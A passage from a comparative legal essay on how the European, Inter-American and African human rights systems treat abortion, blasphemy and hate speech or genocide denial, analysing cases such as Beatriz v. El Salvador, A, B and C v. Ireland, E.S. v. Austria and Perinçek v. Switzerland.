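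The Maputo Protocol's abortion clause refers to the life of the foetus, which is puzzling because an abortion ends that life. Lawyers usually take the reference to cover a foetus that cannot survive. Kenya does not accept the clause, and Uganda accepts it only where its own legislation expressly provides for abortion. Rwanda withdrew its reservation to the clause in 2012.

### Gradual protection in the Americas

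The Inter-American Court first interpreted Article 4(1) in detail in a case about fertility treatment. Costa Rica's Constitutional Chamber had stopped in vitro fertilisation in 2000 because some embryos are lost in the process. In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), the Inter-American Court held that the ban violated the rights to private life and personal liberty, which protect the decision whether to become a parent. It made three points about prenatal life:

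- Conception, for the purposes of Article 4(1), occurs when the embryo implants in the womb. The article does not apply before then.
- An embryo is not a person within the meaning of the article.
- The words "in general" allow exceptions. Protection is "gradual and incremental", which means that it increases as the pregnancy develops.

*Artavia Murillo* undermines the argument that Article 4(1) obliges states to ban every abortion. But it does not specify how much protection a foetus has at a given stage, or when a state must let a woman end a pregnancy. El Salvador later relied on the judgment to defend its abortion law, arguing that protecting the unborn was the general rule and that the state had to choose the least harmful measure when rights conflicted.

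The next major case came from El Salvador, which punishes abortion without any express exception. Manuela, a poor rural woman who could not read, went to hospital with an obstetric emergency in 2008. Staff reported her to the authorities, and a court sentenced her to 30 years in prison for aggravated homicide. She died of cancer while serving the sentence.

In *Manuela v. El Salvador* (2021), the Inter-American Court found that El Salvador had violated Manuela's rights to life, health and equality, among others. Salvadoran law required doctors both to keep patient information confidential and to report suspected crimes. The Court held that confidentiality must come first in an obstetric emergency. It also found that the unclear rules discriminated against women, especially those who could not afford a private hospital. Manuela had been convicted of homicide, so the Court could decide her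 case without ruling on the abortion ban.

### Beatriz v. El Salvador

The ban was much harder to avoid in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of Beatriz and Others v. El Salvador* (2024). The young woman known as Beatriz was 22, lived in poverty and had lupus, a related kidney disease and rheumatoid arthritis. During her first pregnancy she had developed severe pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. In February 2013 doctors confirmed that she was pregnant again, at 11 weeks. Scans showed that the foetus had anencephaly, a condition in which much of the brain does not develop, and could not survive outside the womb.

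The medical committee at Beatriz's hospital met in March and asked several authorities for legal advice, but received contradictory replies. In April the committee concluded that the pregnancy should end before 20 weeks, when the risk to her was lowest. The doctors still did not act, because they feared prosecution. Her lawyers had asked the Constitutional Chamber of El Salvador's Supreme Court to order the hospital to end the pregnancy.

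The Chamber took 48 days to decide. A state forensic institute advised that Beatriz was in no imminent danger, and on 28 May the Chamber rejected her claim. It left the medical decision to her doctors but told them to assume the risks of practising their profession. On 3 June, at about 26 weeks, they performed a caesarean section. The baby died five hours later. Beatriz had spent about 81 days in hospital, away from her one-year-old son. She died in 2017 from pneumonia she caught while being treated after a road accident, and the Inter-American Court found no proven link between her death and the pregnancy.

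In its judgment of 22 November 2024, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that El Salvador had violated Beatriz's rights to personal integrity, private life, health and an effective judicial remedy. It attributed the violations to the lack of clear rules for high-risk pregnancies, which had left doctors unsure what they could lawfully do. Hospital staff and lawyers had to seek permission from one authority after another while the risks to her increased.

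The Court also found that Beatriz had suffered obstetric violence, a term it uses for abuse or neglect by those responsible for a woman's care during pregnancy, childbirth and the period afterwards. Examples include dehumanising treatment, withholding medical care or information, and forcing a woman to undergo a procedure. The Court considered this a form of gender-based violence, which the inter-American treaty on violence against women prohibits.

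The court gave El Salvador one year to adopt guidelines for doctors and judges on pregnancies that endanger a woman's life and health. Its existing protocols covered only ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) and sepsis. El Salvador also had to train hospital staff and judicial officials, offer treatment to four of Beatriz's relatives and pay the family $75,000 in compensation.

### What the Court left undecided about the ban

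The Inter-American Commission had asked the Court to find the total ban disproportionate. It argued that the ban severely harmed Beatriz and could not achieve its aim of protecting life, because her foetus could not survive. Even with a viable foetus, the Commission thought, a high risk to the woman's health would have to be weighed against the protection of prenatal life, which is only gradual. It wanted El Salvador to allow abortion when the foetus cannot survive or when pregnancy threatens the woman's life or seriously threatens her health. It also asked for prosecutions to stop until the law had changed.

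El Salvador replied that there is no human right to abortion. It added that Article 27 of its criminal code, which contains general defences such as necessity, already allowed doctors to end a pregnancy when this was needed to save the woman's life.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights summarised these arguments but did not decide whether the ban complied with the American Convention. It did not order El Salvador to change its criminal law, and it expressly allowed the state to comply with the judgment by amending its medical protocols. It also did not find that the state had violated Beatriz's right to life. The medical opinions on the danger she faced conflicted, and the Court did not see choosing between them as its role.

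Some reports have overstated the ruling, as in the headline of Ms. Magazine's *International Human Rights Court Rules in Favor of Abortion Rights* (2024). CEJIL's *Inter-American Court Condemns El Salvador for Violating Beatriz's Human Rights* (2024), a statement by one of the organisations that represented Beatriz, is more accurate. It presents the ruling as a victory for her and describes the duty to give doctors legal certainty, without claiming that the Court recognised a right to abortion.

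Castaldi (2025), in *Beatriz v. El Salvador*, also goes too far, in the opposite direction, by calling the judgment a loss for abortion on health grounds. The judgment disappointed those who wanted the Court to require such grounds, but the Court did not reject them, and a woman with a similar case could raise the same arguments again.

### Can a protocol solve the problem?

In *Concurring and Partially Dissenting Opinion of Judge Humberto Antonio Sierra Porto*, Sierra Porto (2024) agrees that El Salvador was responsible but thinks the majority misidentified the cause. He argues that the ban itself violated Beatriz's rights, including her rights to life and equality, and that the majority ignored the Court's own case law on reproductive autonomy. Beatriz had asked the Constitutional Chamber in writing to help her end the pregnancy so that she could live to care for her son, but the majority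 relied on a doctor's account of her wishes.

Sierra Porto's most practical objection concerns the necessity defence. A doctor who performs an abortion in El Salvador faces six to twelve years in prison. To rely on necessity, the doctor must first commit what the law treats as a crime and then prove that the danger was real and present or imminent. In Beatriz's case the forensic institute had found no such danger, so her doctors could easily have lost. He points out that the Court has recognised that criminal defamation laws can deter people from speaking even without a conviction, and he sees no reason to reason differently about laws that deter doctors from protecting a patient.

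He also thinks the Court, in finding obstetric violence, seems to have blamed the wrong people. Its definition refers to violence by those providing care, but Beatriz's doctors had recommended ending the pregnancy. The legislature and the Constitutional Chamber were the main obstacles.

Dignity & Democracy (2025) similarly argues that the Court treated legal uncertainty as the problem when it was a symptom of criminalisation. This criticism is largely convincing, because a protocol can set out how doctors should apply an existing legal exception but cannot safely authorise what the criminal code forbids. The majority's remedy therefore works only if El Salvador's necessity defence covers cases like Beatriz's. The majority was reasonably cautious about the danger to her life, because the experts disagreed about it. But that disagreement does not explain why the majority avoided addressing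 the ban's effect on her health, since El Salvador itself accepted that she risked serious complications.

### Why consensus did not decide A, B and C v. Ireland

The European Court has long avoided deciding when life begins. In *Vo v. France* (2004), a hospital confused two patients with the same surname, and a doctor's mistake ended a wanted pregnancy at about five months. French law did not treat this as homicide. The Court found no violation of the right to life and left the question of when that right begins to each state. It added that, even if the right applied to a foetus, France had provided enough protection by allowing Mrs Vo to seek damages.

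Women who want an abortion usually rely on the right to private life in Article 8. The leading case is *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010). *Developing Regional Abortion Jurisprudence* (Ngwena, 2013) examines it in detail. At the time, Ireland allowed abortion only when there was a real and substantial risk to the woman's life, and all three applicants had travelled to the United Kingdom for abortions.

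A was a single mother recovering from alcoholism and depression. Her four children were in foster care, and she feared that another baby would cause a relapse. B had become pregnant unintentionally and was not ready to have a child. The European Court accepted that Irish law interfered with their private lives but held by eleven votes to six that the interference was justified.

A European consensus would normally have helped A and B by narrowing the state's margin of appreciation. The Court found that about 40 of the 47 member states would have allowed A an abortion on grounds of health and well-being, and about 35 would have allowed B one on grounds of well-being alone. In *Fedotova*, 30 states were enough to narrow the margin on recognising same-sex couples.

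The Court found that most European states agreed on when to allow abortion but not on when life begins. Because it considered the interests of the woman and the foetus so closely connected, it held that a state's latitude in deciding when life begins extended to how the state balanced those interests. It also gave weight to the moral views that Irish voters had expressed in referendums, and to the fact that women could lawfully travel abroad for an abortion and receive information and aftercare in Ireland.

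This is the weakest part of the judgment. States that disagree about when life begins can still agree on when a woman may end a pregnancy, and most of them did. The six dissenting judges objected to letting national moral views override that agreement. The Court also relied on women being able to travel abroad, which is of little use to a woman too ill or too poor to leave. Ireland removed the restriction from its constitution after a referendum in 2018, but the Court has not abandoned its reasoning.

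### Lawful abortion must be available in practice

C won her case. She had been treated for cancer and feared that her pregnancy threatened her life, which would have entitled her to an abortion in Ireland. But her doctors could not tell her clearly whether she qualified, and there was no effective procedure for finding out. The European Court held that Ireland had failed to make this existing legal right usable in practice.

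The Court had established this principle in *Tysiąc v. Poland* (2007). Alicja Tysiąc was severely short-sighted and feared that a third pregnancy would damage her eyesight. Polish law allowed abortion when pregnancy endangered a woman's health, but specialists refused to confirm that she qualified, and she could not challenge them in time. Her eyesight deteriorated after the birth.

The judges recognised that the threat of prosecution discourages doctors from performing even lawful abortions. They held that a state that permits abortion must not "limit real possibilities to obtain it". As Ngwena explains, the judgment requires a procedure in which the woman can be heard and a competent body considers her views, gives written reasons for a refusal, and decides quickly enough for the decision to be useful.

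More recent Polish cases concern the law itself. In October 2020, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the provision allowing abortion for serious foetal abnormalities. The ruling took effect in January 2021, just before M.L. was due to have a lawful abortion on that ground, and she had to travel abroad for the procedure. In *M.L. v. Poland* (2023), the European Court found a violation because irregularly appointed judges took part in the ruling, so the restriction had no proper legal basis.

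The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A.R. v. Poland* (2025) concerned the three months before the ruling took effect. A.R. was 15 weeks pregnant when the Polish court announced its decision, and tests soon confirmed a serious genetic disorder. Abortion on that ground was still lawful, but the authorities could have made it unlawful at any time by publishing the ruling. She went to the Netherlands for an abortion and paid about €1,500 for the journey and the procedure. The European Court found that the uncertainty and the defects in the Polish court's composition violated her right to private life. According to Notes from Poland's *European court rules Poland violated rights of woman who traveled abroad* (2025), the judges noted that it was unclear whether the restriction had already taken effect.

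The judgment became final in February 2026. The European Court did not decide in either case whether Poland could ban abortion for foetal abnormalities through a lawful procedure and with clear notice. It also rejected both women's complaints of inhuman or degrading treatment. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The ECtHR’s use of Minimalist Strategies in Reproductive Cases* argues that this kind of narrow ruling hinders the development of reproductive rights.

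Opinio Juris' *A Deafening Silence* (2025) argues that in *Beatriz* the Inter-American Court abandoned its own case law for the European Court's focus on procedure. The similarity is clear, but the European Court usually takes this approach when national law plainly permits the abortion, whereas it was uncertain whether Salvadoran law permitted one at all.

### Africa: an express duty and little case law

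The Maputo Protocol resolves much of what the European and Inter-American courts have left open. A state bound by Article 14(2)(c) must allow abortion on the listed grounds and cannot cite a lack of consensus as a reason not to.

The African Commission explained the clause in its non-binding General Comment No. 2 (2014). It called on states to remove unnecessary obstacles, such as requiring approval from several doctors or a committee. It also said that a woman does not need a psychiatric examination to show a risk to her mental health, and that states should not prosecute women for using abortion services the Protocol entitles them to.

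Neither the African Commission nor the African Court appears to have decided a case on access to abortion. Ngwena recommends that, when they do, they adopt the European rule that abortion law must be clear and that women must have a quick way to challenge a refusal. Many African states inherited colonial criminal codes that ban abortion with brief exceptions and give doctors no guidance, so a formal right may be of little practical use.

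Ngwena advises against copying the European Court's reluctance to recognise a right to abortion itself. His advice is sound for states that have accepted Article 14(2)(c), because they have already agreed to its grounds for abortion. The argument is harder to make for other states. The African Charter has no express right to privacy, so he would rely on its rights to equality, life, dignity and health. An African court could find a right to abortion in these rights, but it would have to interpret general words much as a court in Europe or the Americas would.

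### Two pregnancies in three systems

If Beatriz had lived in a European country with El Salvador's laws, the European Court would probably have found a violation because she had no quick and reliable way to learn whether her doctors could act. Her claim would be strongest if national law allowed abortion to save a woman's life, as Irish law did. If the law clearly prohibited abortion even to save her life, she would need the Court to rule on the ban itself. The Court did not decide that question in *A, B and C*, although it stressed that a state's discretion was not unlimited. A claim based only on danger to her health would be difficult, since applicant A lost on that ground.

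An African state that had accepted Article 14(2)(c) would have to authorise Beatriz's abortion because of the danger to her health, and the condition of the foetus would probably support her claim too. She would not need to rely on unclear procedures. Enforcing the state's duty would be harder, because few African states let individuals sue them in the African Court.

No regional human rights court has held that a state must let a healthy woman end a healthy pregnancy at ten weeks because she does not want a child. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar claim by the second applicant in *A, B and C v. Ireland*, and the Inter-American Court has not decided one. In the African system, the Maputo Protocol's list of grounds for abortion does not include a woman's request alone.

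None of the three systems has required states to prohibit abortion on request. Argentina, Italy and South Africa all allow it early in pregnancy. In *Boso v. Italy* (2002), the European Court rejected a complaint by a man whose wife had ended a pregnancy without his agreement. The Inter-American Court has held that the protection of prenatal life increases gradually as it develops, which also leaves room for laws like Argentina's.

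The systems differ most when pregnancy threatens a woman's health but not her life. The Maputo Protocol requires states to allow abortion in that situation, the European Court let Ireland refuse it, and the Inter-American Court has not yet decided the question.

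## Blasphemy and insult to religion

States that ban films for insulting a religion often claim to be protecting the rights of its believers. The European Court has accepted that claim several times. The Inter-American Court ruled against such a ban in 2001 because the American Convention prohibits almost all prior censorship, whatever the subject.

People use "blasphemy" for several kinds of speech that the law treats differently. Arguing that a scripture is false is criticism of doctrine. Drawing a prophet as a drunk may insult the feelings of those who revere him, and urging a crowd to attack those believers is incitement to violence. International standards protect criticism of doctrine and let states punish incitement. The regional bodies differ mainly on insult.

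### Two films

In May 1985 the Otto-Preminger-Institut, an arts association in Innsbruck, Austria, planned six showings of *Das Liebeskonzil* ("Council in Heaven"). The film, adapted from an 1894 play, portrays God as senile, Christ as feeble-minded and Mary as promiscuous. They ask the Devil to devise a punishment for humanity, and he invents syphilis. The association sold tickets only to people aged 17 or over, and its announcement made clear that the film satirised Christian belief. At the request of the Catholic diocese, prosecutors charged the association's manager with disparaging religious doctrines. A court ordered the film seized the day before the first showing, and the audience heard a reading of the script instead. The prosecutors later dropped the charge, but another court order made it impossible to show the film in Austria.

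In *Case of Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights upheld both orders by six votes to three. It reasoned that freedom of religion, under Article 9 of the European Convention, includes respect for believers' religious feelings. Protecting those feelings therefore counted as protecting "the rights of others", one of the aims for which Article 10 lets states restrict expression. The Court said speakers had a duty to avoid remarks that were "gratuitously offensive" and added nothing to public debate. It allowed Austria a margin of appreciation because Europeans had no uniform view of religion's importance in society. It also gave weight to the region's Catholic majority (87%, according to the government).

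The three dissenting judges found no right to protection of religious feelings in the Convention. They accepted that states may sometimes restrict abusive attacks on a religious group, but thought that an age limit and a clear warning were enough here. The majority answered that wide advertising had made the showings public enough to cause offence. This is unconvincing, because people who stayed away could be offended only by knowing that others were watching. A right to be spared that knowledge could justify banning almost any work hostile to religion. The original play was staged in Innsbruck in 1992, and prosecutors dropped the complaints that followed.

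The Inter-American case concerned Martin Scorsese's film *The Last Temptation of Christ*, which includes a fantasy scene where Jesus marries Mary Magdalene. Chile's film classification council first rejected the film, then approved it for adults in 1996. Seven people went to court in the name of Jesus Christ, the Catholic Church and themselves. In 1997 the Santiago Court of Appeal annulled the approval, ruling that the film deformed the image of Christ, and the Supreme Court agreed.

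In *Olmedo Bustos v. Chile* (2001), the Inter-American Court held that Chile's ban on the film *The Last Temptation of Christ* violated freedom of expression. Article 13 of the American Convention forbids prior censorship, meaning official control that stops expression before it reaches the public. The only exception relevant to films lets states restrict access to public entertainment to protect children, and Chile's ban applied to adults. The Court did not weigh the film's merits against the offence it caused or consider how many Chileans were Catholic.

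The Court ordered Chile to allow the film and to change its legal system, including the constitutional provision permitting film censorship. Chile amended its constitution later in 2001, but the film did not reach cinemas immediately. Reuters' *Chile at Odds Over 'Last Temptation of Christ'* reported that, fourteen years after the film's release, lawyers were asking the Court to press the government to lift the ban. The Court closed the case in 2003 after finding that Chile had complied.

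### Penalties after publication in the Americas

The two courts ruled differently on the films largely because their treaties are worded differently. Article 10 of the European Convention does not ban prior censorship and expressly lets states license cinemas. The European Court examines advance bans with particular care but can uphold them. Under the American Convention, the seizure in Innsbruck would have been unlawful however offensive the film was.

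The Chilean case left open what a state may do after a film has been shown. Article 13(2) allows penalties after publication if the law expressly provides for them and they are necessary to protect certain interests, including public morals and "the rights or reputations of others". If Chile had allowed the screening and then fined the cinema's owner, the Court would have had to decide whether those rights include respect for religious feelings.

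One passage in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' judgment on Chile's film ban suggests that a film that offends believers might not violate their freedom of religion. The applicants, who wanted to see the film, argued that the ban violated their own freedom of conscience and religion. The Court rejected this because the ban had not stopped anyone from keeping, changing, professing or spreading their beliefs. Believers who dislike a film also keep all those freedoms. But the judges were not considering a claim by offended believers, and they heard little argument on their behalf. Chile's government opposed the ban, and the Court refused to let the people who had obtained it take part in the case, though one of them later sent a written opinion.

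The judgment cites *Otto-Preminger* for the principle that free expression covers ideas that shock or offend, without mentioning that Austria won. The citation shows neither approval nor rejection of the European Court's position on religious feelings.

In a 2008 joint declaration, the free-expression rapporteurs of the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the OAS and the African Commission stated that religions, unlike people, have no reputation for the law to protect. The declaration would help a speaker facing a fine, but it does not bind the Inter-American Court.

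### From *Wingrove* to *Rabczewska*

In *Wingrove v. United Kingdom* (1996), two years after *Otto-Preminger*, the European Court allowed another advance ban. The British film classification board had refused a certificate for an 18-minute video that showed Saint Teresa of Ávila in erotic scenes with the crucified Christ, so nobody could lawfully distribute it. The Court noted that prosecutions for blasphemy were becoming rare in Europe and that there were strong arguments for abolishing the offence, but found too little common ground among states to call such laws unnecessary. England and Wales abolished blasphemy as an offence in 2008.

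The most disputed case came from Vienna. In 2009 a woman known as E.S. gave seminars on Islam at the education institute of the right-wing Freedom Party. About thirty people attended each one, including an undercover journalist. E.S. referred to traditional accounts that Muhammad married Aisha when she was six and consummated the marriage when she was nine, and asked what to call this if not paedophilia. Prosecutors charged her with inciting hatred, but the court convicted her of disparaging religious doctrines and fined her €480.

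The Austrian courts did not dispute the ages, but objected that E.S. had accused Muhammad of a general sexual preference for children without evidence. They pointed out that the marriage had lasted into Aisha's adulthood and that his first wife was fifteen years older than him. In *Case of E.S. v. Austria* (2018), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the conviction. They distanced themselves slightly from the point about the length of the marriage, but agreed that her remarks were value judgments without a sufficient factual basis and that she had not been trying to contribute to an objective debate about child marriage. The Austrian courts could therefore treat the remarks as an abusive attack that might stir up prejudice and threaten religious peace. The fine was near the bottom of the legal range.

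Rafig Tagiyev, an Azerbaijani writer, published an article in 2006 that compared European and Islamic values and described Muhammad in insulting terms. A court sentenced him to three years in prison and his editor, Samir Huseynov, to four. They spent more than thirteen months in detention before a presidential pardon. In *Tagiyev and Huseynov v. Azerbaijan* (2019), the European Court accepted that some readers might see the remarks as an abusive attack on Muhammad, but it ruled for both men. The national courts had adopted an expert's finding that the article was incitement without considering the article's context or weighing the rights involved. The European Court also found the prison sentences far too severe.

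*Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022) concerned a pop singer who told an interviewer that she found dinosaurs more convincing than the Bible, and that its authors were drunk on wine and smoking cannabis. Polish courts fined her about €1,160 for offending religious feelings. The European Court found a violation by six votes to one. It held that the Polish courts had not properly weighed her freedom of expression against the rights of believers, or shown that her remarks were likely to stir up religious intolerance.

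### Is there a consistent test?

Under the European Court of Human Rights' test in *E.S.*, believers must tolerate people who deny their faith or even spread doctrines hostile to it. A state may intervene when speech goes beyond critical denial and is likely to incite religious intolerance, for example through an abusive attack on an object of veneration. National courts should consider the words, their context, any factual basis and the severity of the penalty. If they do this carefully, the European Court needs strong reasons to overrule them.

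This explains the results since 2018 fairly well. Austria's courts gave detailed reasons and imposed a small fine, whereas the courts in Azerbaijan and Poland did not give adequate reasons. But speakers need to know in advance what the law permits, and this test does little to help them. It depends so heavily on how thoroughly judges later explain their decisions that the same statement could be punishable in Austria and protected in Poland.

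In the older *Otto-Preminger* case, the Court mainly considered whether the film insulted Catholics, while in *Rabczewska* it considered whether the remarks were likely to turn people against believers. The Court may be moving from protecting feelings towards preventing intolerance, which would be an improvement. If so, *E.S.* falls awkwardly between the two approaches. The Vienna trial court had found no proof that the applicant meant to disparage all Muslims, yet the European Court accepted that her words contained elements of incitement to intolerance. It also cited *Otto-Preminger* and *Wingrove* with approval, so those rulings still stand.

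Bougiakiotis (2018), in *E.S. v Austria*, objects that the Court protects religious feelings but would never protect a socialist or a vegan from provocative attacks on their convictions. Article 9 also covers non-religious beliefs, and its text gives no reason to treat them differently. The Court's best defence is that extreme attacks can make believers afraid to practise their religion openly. That concern is serious, especially for a minority, but it calls for evidence of intimidation, and the Court pointed to none in the Innsbruck or Vienna cases.

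The European Centre for Law and Justice, a Christian legal group, argued against the conviction in *E.S.*, warning that criminal penalties would deter open debate about religion.

The Court's use of European consensus is also open to criticism. The judgment in *E.S.* quotes a 2008 report by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which noted that most European states had abolished blasphemy as an offence. The report recommended that the rest do the same and that states punish religious insult only when it includes incitement to hatred. The judgment also quotes the UN Human Rights Committee, which considers blasphemy laws incompatible with the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights unless they target incitement. The judges discussed neither text in their reasoning. They gave Austria a wide margin because they found no uniform European conception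 of how to protect religious convictions from attack. As in the Irish abortion case, the Court found no consensus because it asked a broader question than the one on which most states agreed.

### Africa: the Commission's principles and the Kano ruling

The African Commission's *Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa* (2019) is less favourable to blasphemy laws than the European Court is. Principle 9 requires a restriction to have a clear legal basis, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate. Legitimate aims include public order and the rights of others, but not public morals. Under Principle 23, states must prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, but must not prohibit speech that merely offends or disturbs. The Declaration is not binding, and neither the African Commission nor the African Court appears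 to have decided a complaint about a blasphemy law.

The ECOWAS Court has. Expression Now, a Nigerian human rights organisation, challenged two laws in the northern state of Kano:

- **Section 210 of the Penal Code** punishes anyone who publicly insults a religion in a way likely to cause a breach of the peace, with up to two years in prison. Mubarak Bala, an atheist, received 24 years under this and another section for Facebook posts. An appeal court later reduced his sentence.
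- **Section 382(b) of the Sharia Penal Code** prescribes death for abusing the Prophet Muhammad. In August 2020 a court imposed that sentence on Yahaya Sharif-Aminu, a musician who had no lawyer at his trial, for a message on WhatsApp.

In *Expression Now Human Rights Initiative v. The Federal Republic of Nigeria* (2025), the ECOWAS Court found that two blasphemy laws, Section 210 and Section 382(b), violated freedom of expression. Section 210 had a legitimate aim, but its wording on breach of the peace was too vague. Section 382(b) was clear enough and had a legitimate aim, for which the court cited *E.S. v. Austria*, but death was a disproportionate punishment for an insult. The court used Principle 9 of the African Commission's Declaration but did not discuss Principle 23, which would have made it harder to accept a ban on mere insult.

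Their reasoning on clarity is odd, because the breach-of-the-peace wording at least limits the offence to dangerous situations, while people can easily disagree about what counts as "abusing" a prophet.

The ECOWAS Court ordered Nigeria to repeal or amend both sections and any similar laws. Humanists UK's *Nigeria must strike down blasphemy law* (2025) overstates the ruling, since amendment would be enough. The judges suggested that blasphemy laws could help keep the peace in a deeply religious society. They pointed to hate speech laws, which usually lead to fines or, in severe cases, prison, as a less restrictive alternative to the death penalty. They did not decide whether Kano could keep its blasphemy offence with a lighter sentence. They also rejected a claim that Nigeria had failed to prevent mobs from killing people accused of blasphemy, because the applicant organisation offered only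 online newspaper reports as evidence.

Nigeria has been slow to comply. According to Media Rights Agenda's *ECOWAS Court Issues Writ of Execution Directing Federal Government to Obey Judgment*, the court's registrar sent the attorney-general a formal demand for compliance in October 2025, six months after the judgment. Sharif-Aminu was still in prison in the summer of 2026. Kumar's *Nigerian man sentenced to death over WhatsApp song faces new delay* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had cancelled a hearing in his case. A Kano appeal court overturned his conviction in 2021 and ordered a retrial, which he has been fighting.

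### A lecture about a religion's founder

Suppose a lecturer tells forty people in a public hall that the founder of a religion was a fraud who invented revelations to seduce his followers. She does not call for violence or say anything about believers today. A listener records the talk and complains to the police.

In Europe, *E.S.* would support a small fine if the national courts explained why the lecturer's remarks were an abusive attack likely to stir up intolerance. She would have a good chance of winning if the courts noted only that believers felt insulted, as in *Rabczewska*, or if they sent her to prison for years, as in *Tagiyev*. The Court has not held that a state must punish this kind of insult, so a country with no blasphemy law could leave her unpunished.

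A state bound by the American Convention cannot ban a lecture in advance on the ground that it might insult believers. The Inter-American Court has not decided whether the state could fine the speaker afterwards.

In Africa, the Commission's Declaration would support her if the lecture merely offended people. The ECOWAS Court's ruling would protect her from execution and from a vaguely worded law, but it might not protect her from a fine under a clearly worded one.

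## Hate speech, genocide denial and abuse of rights

All three systems let a state punish someone who urges a crowd to attack a minority. They are harder to compare on genocide denial and on speech that stirs up hatred without calling for violence. The European Court sometimes holds that such speakers cannot rely on freedom of expression, in which case the state does not have to justify the penalty.

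### What the clauses say

| Treaty | Limits on expression | Hatred | Abuse of rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention | Article 10(2): restrictions "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for listed aims, including preventing disorder and protecting "the reputation or rights of others" | No specific clause | Article 17: nobody has a right to perform an act "aimed at the destruction of any of the rights and freedoms" in the Convention |
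| American Convention | Article 13(2): no prior censorship; penalties afterwards if the law provides for them and they are necessary | Article 13(5): advocacy of hatred that amounts to "incitements to lawless violence or to any other similar action" is among the "offenses punishable by law" | Article 29(a): no reading of the Convention may let a state, group or person "suppress the enjoyment or exercise" of its rights |
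| African Charter | Article 9(2): a right to express opinions "within the law"; Article 27(2): due regard for "the rights of others, collective security, morality and common interest" | No specific clause | No equivalent |

Article 17 of the European Convention is an abuse-of-rights clause. Its drafters feared that people might use Convention rights to claim a right to destroy the rights of others. Article 29(a) of the American Convention is similar, but it appears among rules on interpretation, and the Inter-American Court is not known to have used it to deny a speaker protection.

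The African Court ruled in 2014, in the case of the jailed journalist from Burkina Faso, that the phrase "within the law" in the African Charter does not let a government restrict any speech it chooses to outlaw, though the wording seems to allow it. A restriction must have a clear legal basis, serve a legitimate purpose and be necessary and proportionate, which is much the same test as in Article 10(2) of the European Convention.

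### Two routes in Europe

The European Court may review a speaker's conviction in either of two ways. Under Article 17, if the judges find that the speaker aimed to destroy other people's rights, the complaint falls outside the Convention, and they reject it without considering whether the penalty was excessive. Under Article 10(2), they treat the conviction as an interference with freedom of expression, and the state must show that it answered a pressing social need. The judges then consider the audience, the likely harm and the severity of the sentence.

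The case of Roger Garaudy, a French philosopher and former politician, involved both. In a 1995 book, he called the murder of six million Jews a "myth", disputed the existence of the gas chambers and argued that the Nazis' "final solution" meant deportation. French courts convicted him in five parallel cases. He received suspended prison sentences and fines totalling 170,000 francs, about €26,000.

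In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 17 to Garaudy's convictions for denying crimes against humanity. The court described the Holocaust as a clearly established fact that historians do not debate, and concluded that his real purpose was to rehabilitate the Nazi regime and accuse its victims of falsifying history. He had also been convicted of racial defamation and incitement to racial hatred for passages about Israel and the Jewish community. The court doubted that Article 10 protected those passages either, but left the question open and found these convictions justified under Article 10(2).

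The Court later treated a Holocaust denier differently. Udo Pastörs led the far-right National Democratic Party in a German regional parliament. In January 2010, the day after Holocaust Remembrance Day, he gave a speech there about a wartime shipwreck. He referred to the "so-called Holocaust" and accused his opponents of imposing "Auschwitz projections" on the German people. A German court gave him an eight-month suspended sentence for defamation and violating the memory of the dead.

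In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights weighed the conviction under Article 10(2) and used Article 17 as a reason for upholding it. Speech in parliament normally has strong protection, but the parliament itself had lifted Pastörs's immunity. He had also planned his words and hidden his Holocaust denial among lawful remarks. The Court considered the sentence "not insignificant" but proportionate, and rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded.

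The headline of the Court's press release, *Holocaust denial is not protected by the European Convention on Human Rights* (2019), oversimplifies the judgment. The judges weighed Pastörs's conviction before ruling against him, and said they would choose between the two routes case by case. They took the same approach earlier that year to a complaint by Richard Williamson, a bishop convicted in Germany of Holocaust denial. According to IRIS, a European legal newsletter, they noted that his penalty of 90 daily fines of €20 was very lenient.

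A Holocaust denier will probably lose under either Article 17 or Article 10(2), but the choice of article matters if the sentence is harsh. The Article 17 reasoning in *Garaudy* would have been the same if France had imprisoned him for ten years, whereas under Article 10(2) he could have won because of the length of the sentence.

It is also hard to predict whether the Court will apply Article 17 or weigh a case under Article 10. The Court says it uses Article 17 only in extreme cases, where the abuse is immediately clear. Yet it has treated two fairly similar messages differently. It applied Article 17 to a British man who linked all Muslims in the country with terrorism, but used Article 10 to review the conviction of a Belgian politician whose election leaflets portrayed non-European immigrants as criminals. Judge Johannes Silvis, who favoured using Article 17 in the *Perinçek* case, acknowledged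 that the Court's approach had not been uniform and described four versions of it.

### Perinçek and the Armenian genocide

Doğu Perinçek, the chairman of the Turkish Workers' Party, spoke at three events in Switzerland in 2005. In Lausanne he told a press conference that "the allegations of the 'Armenian genocide' are an international lie". At a rally near Bern he said that "there was no genocide of the Armenians in 1915" and described the violence as a battle between peoples. He did not deny that massacres and deportations had taken place, but he disputed that they were genocide and blamed Western powers and Tsarist Russia for provoking the violence.

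A Swiss court convicted him of denying a genocide. It imposed an immediate fine of 3,000 francs and a suspended penalty of 90 daily fines of 100 francs each, and ordered him to pay 1,000 francs to an Armenian association.

In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held by ten votes to seven that Switzerland had violated Perinçek's freedom of expression under Article 10. It weighed that freedom against the right of Armenians to respect for their dignity and for an identity built partly on the memory of genocide. The Court ruled on Article 17, which prohibits abuse of rights, only after finding this violation, concluding by thirteen votes to four that there were no grounds to apply it.

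The majority saw his statements as political speech on a matter of public interest. His accusations were aimed mainly at "imperialists", and he had not called for hatred of Armenians. The majority did not think his remarks at three public events had hurt Armenians badly enough to require a criminal penalty. No treaty in force for Switzerland clearly required it to punish genocide denial as such. The Swiss courts had also failed to consider whether the conviction was necessary, and any criminal conviction is a serious restriction on speech. European laws on denial varied widely, so the majority gave them little weight.

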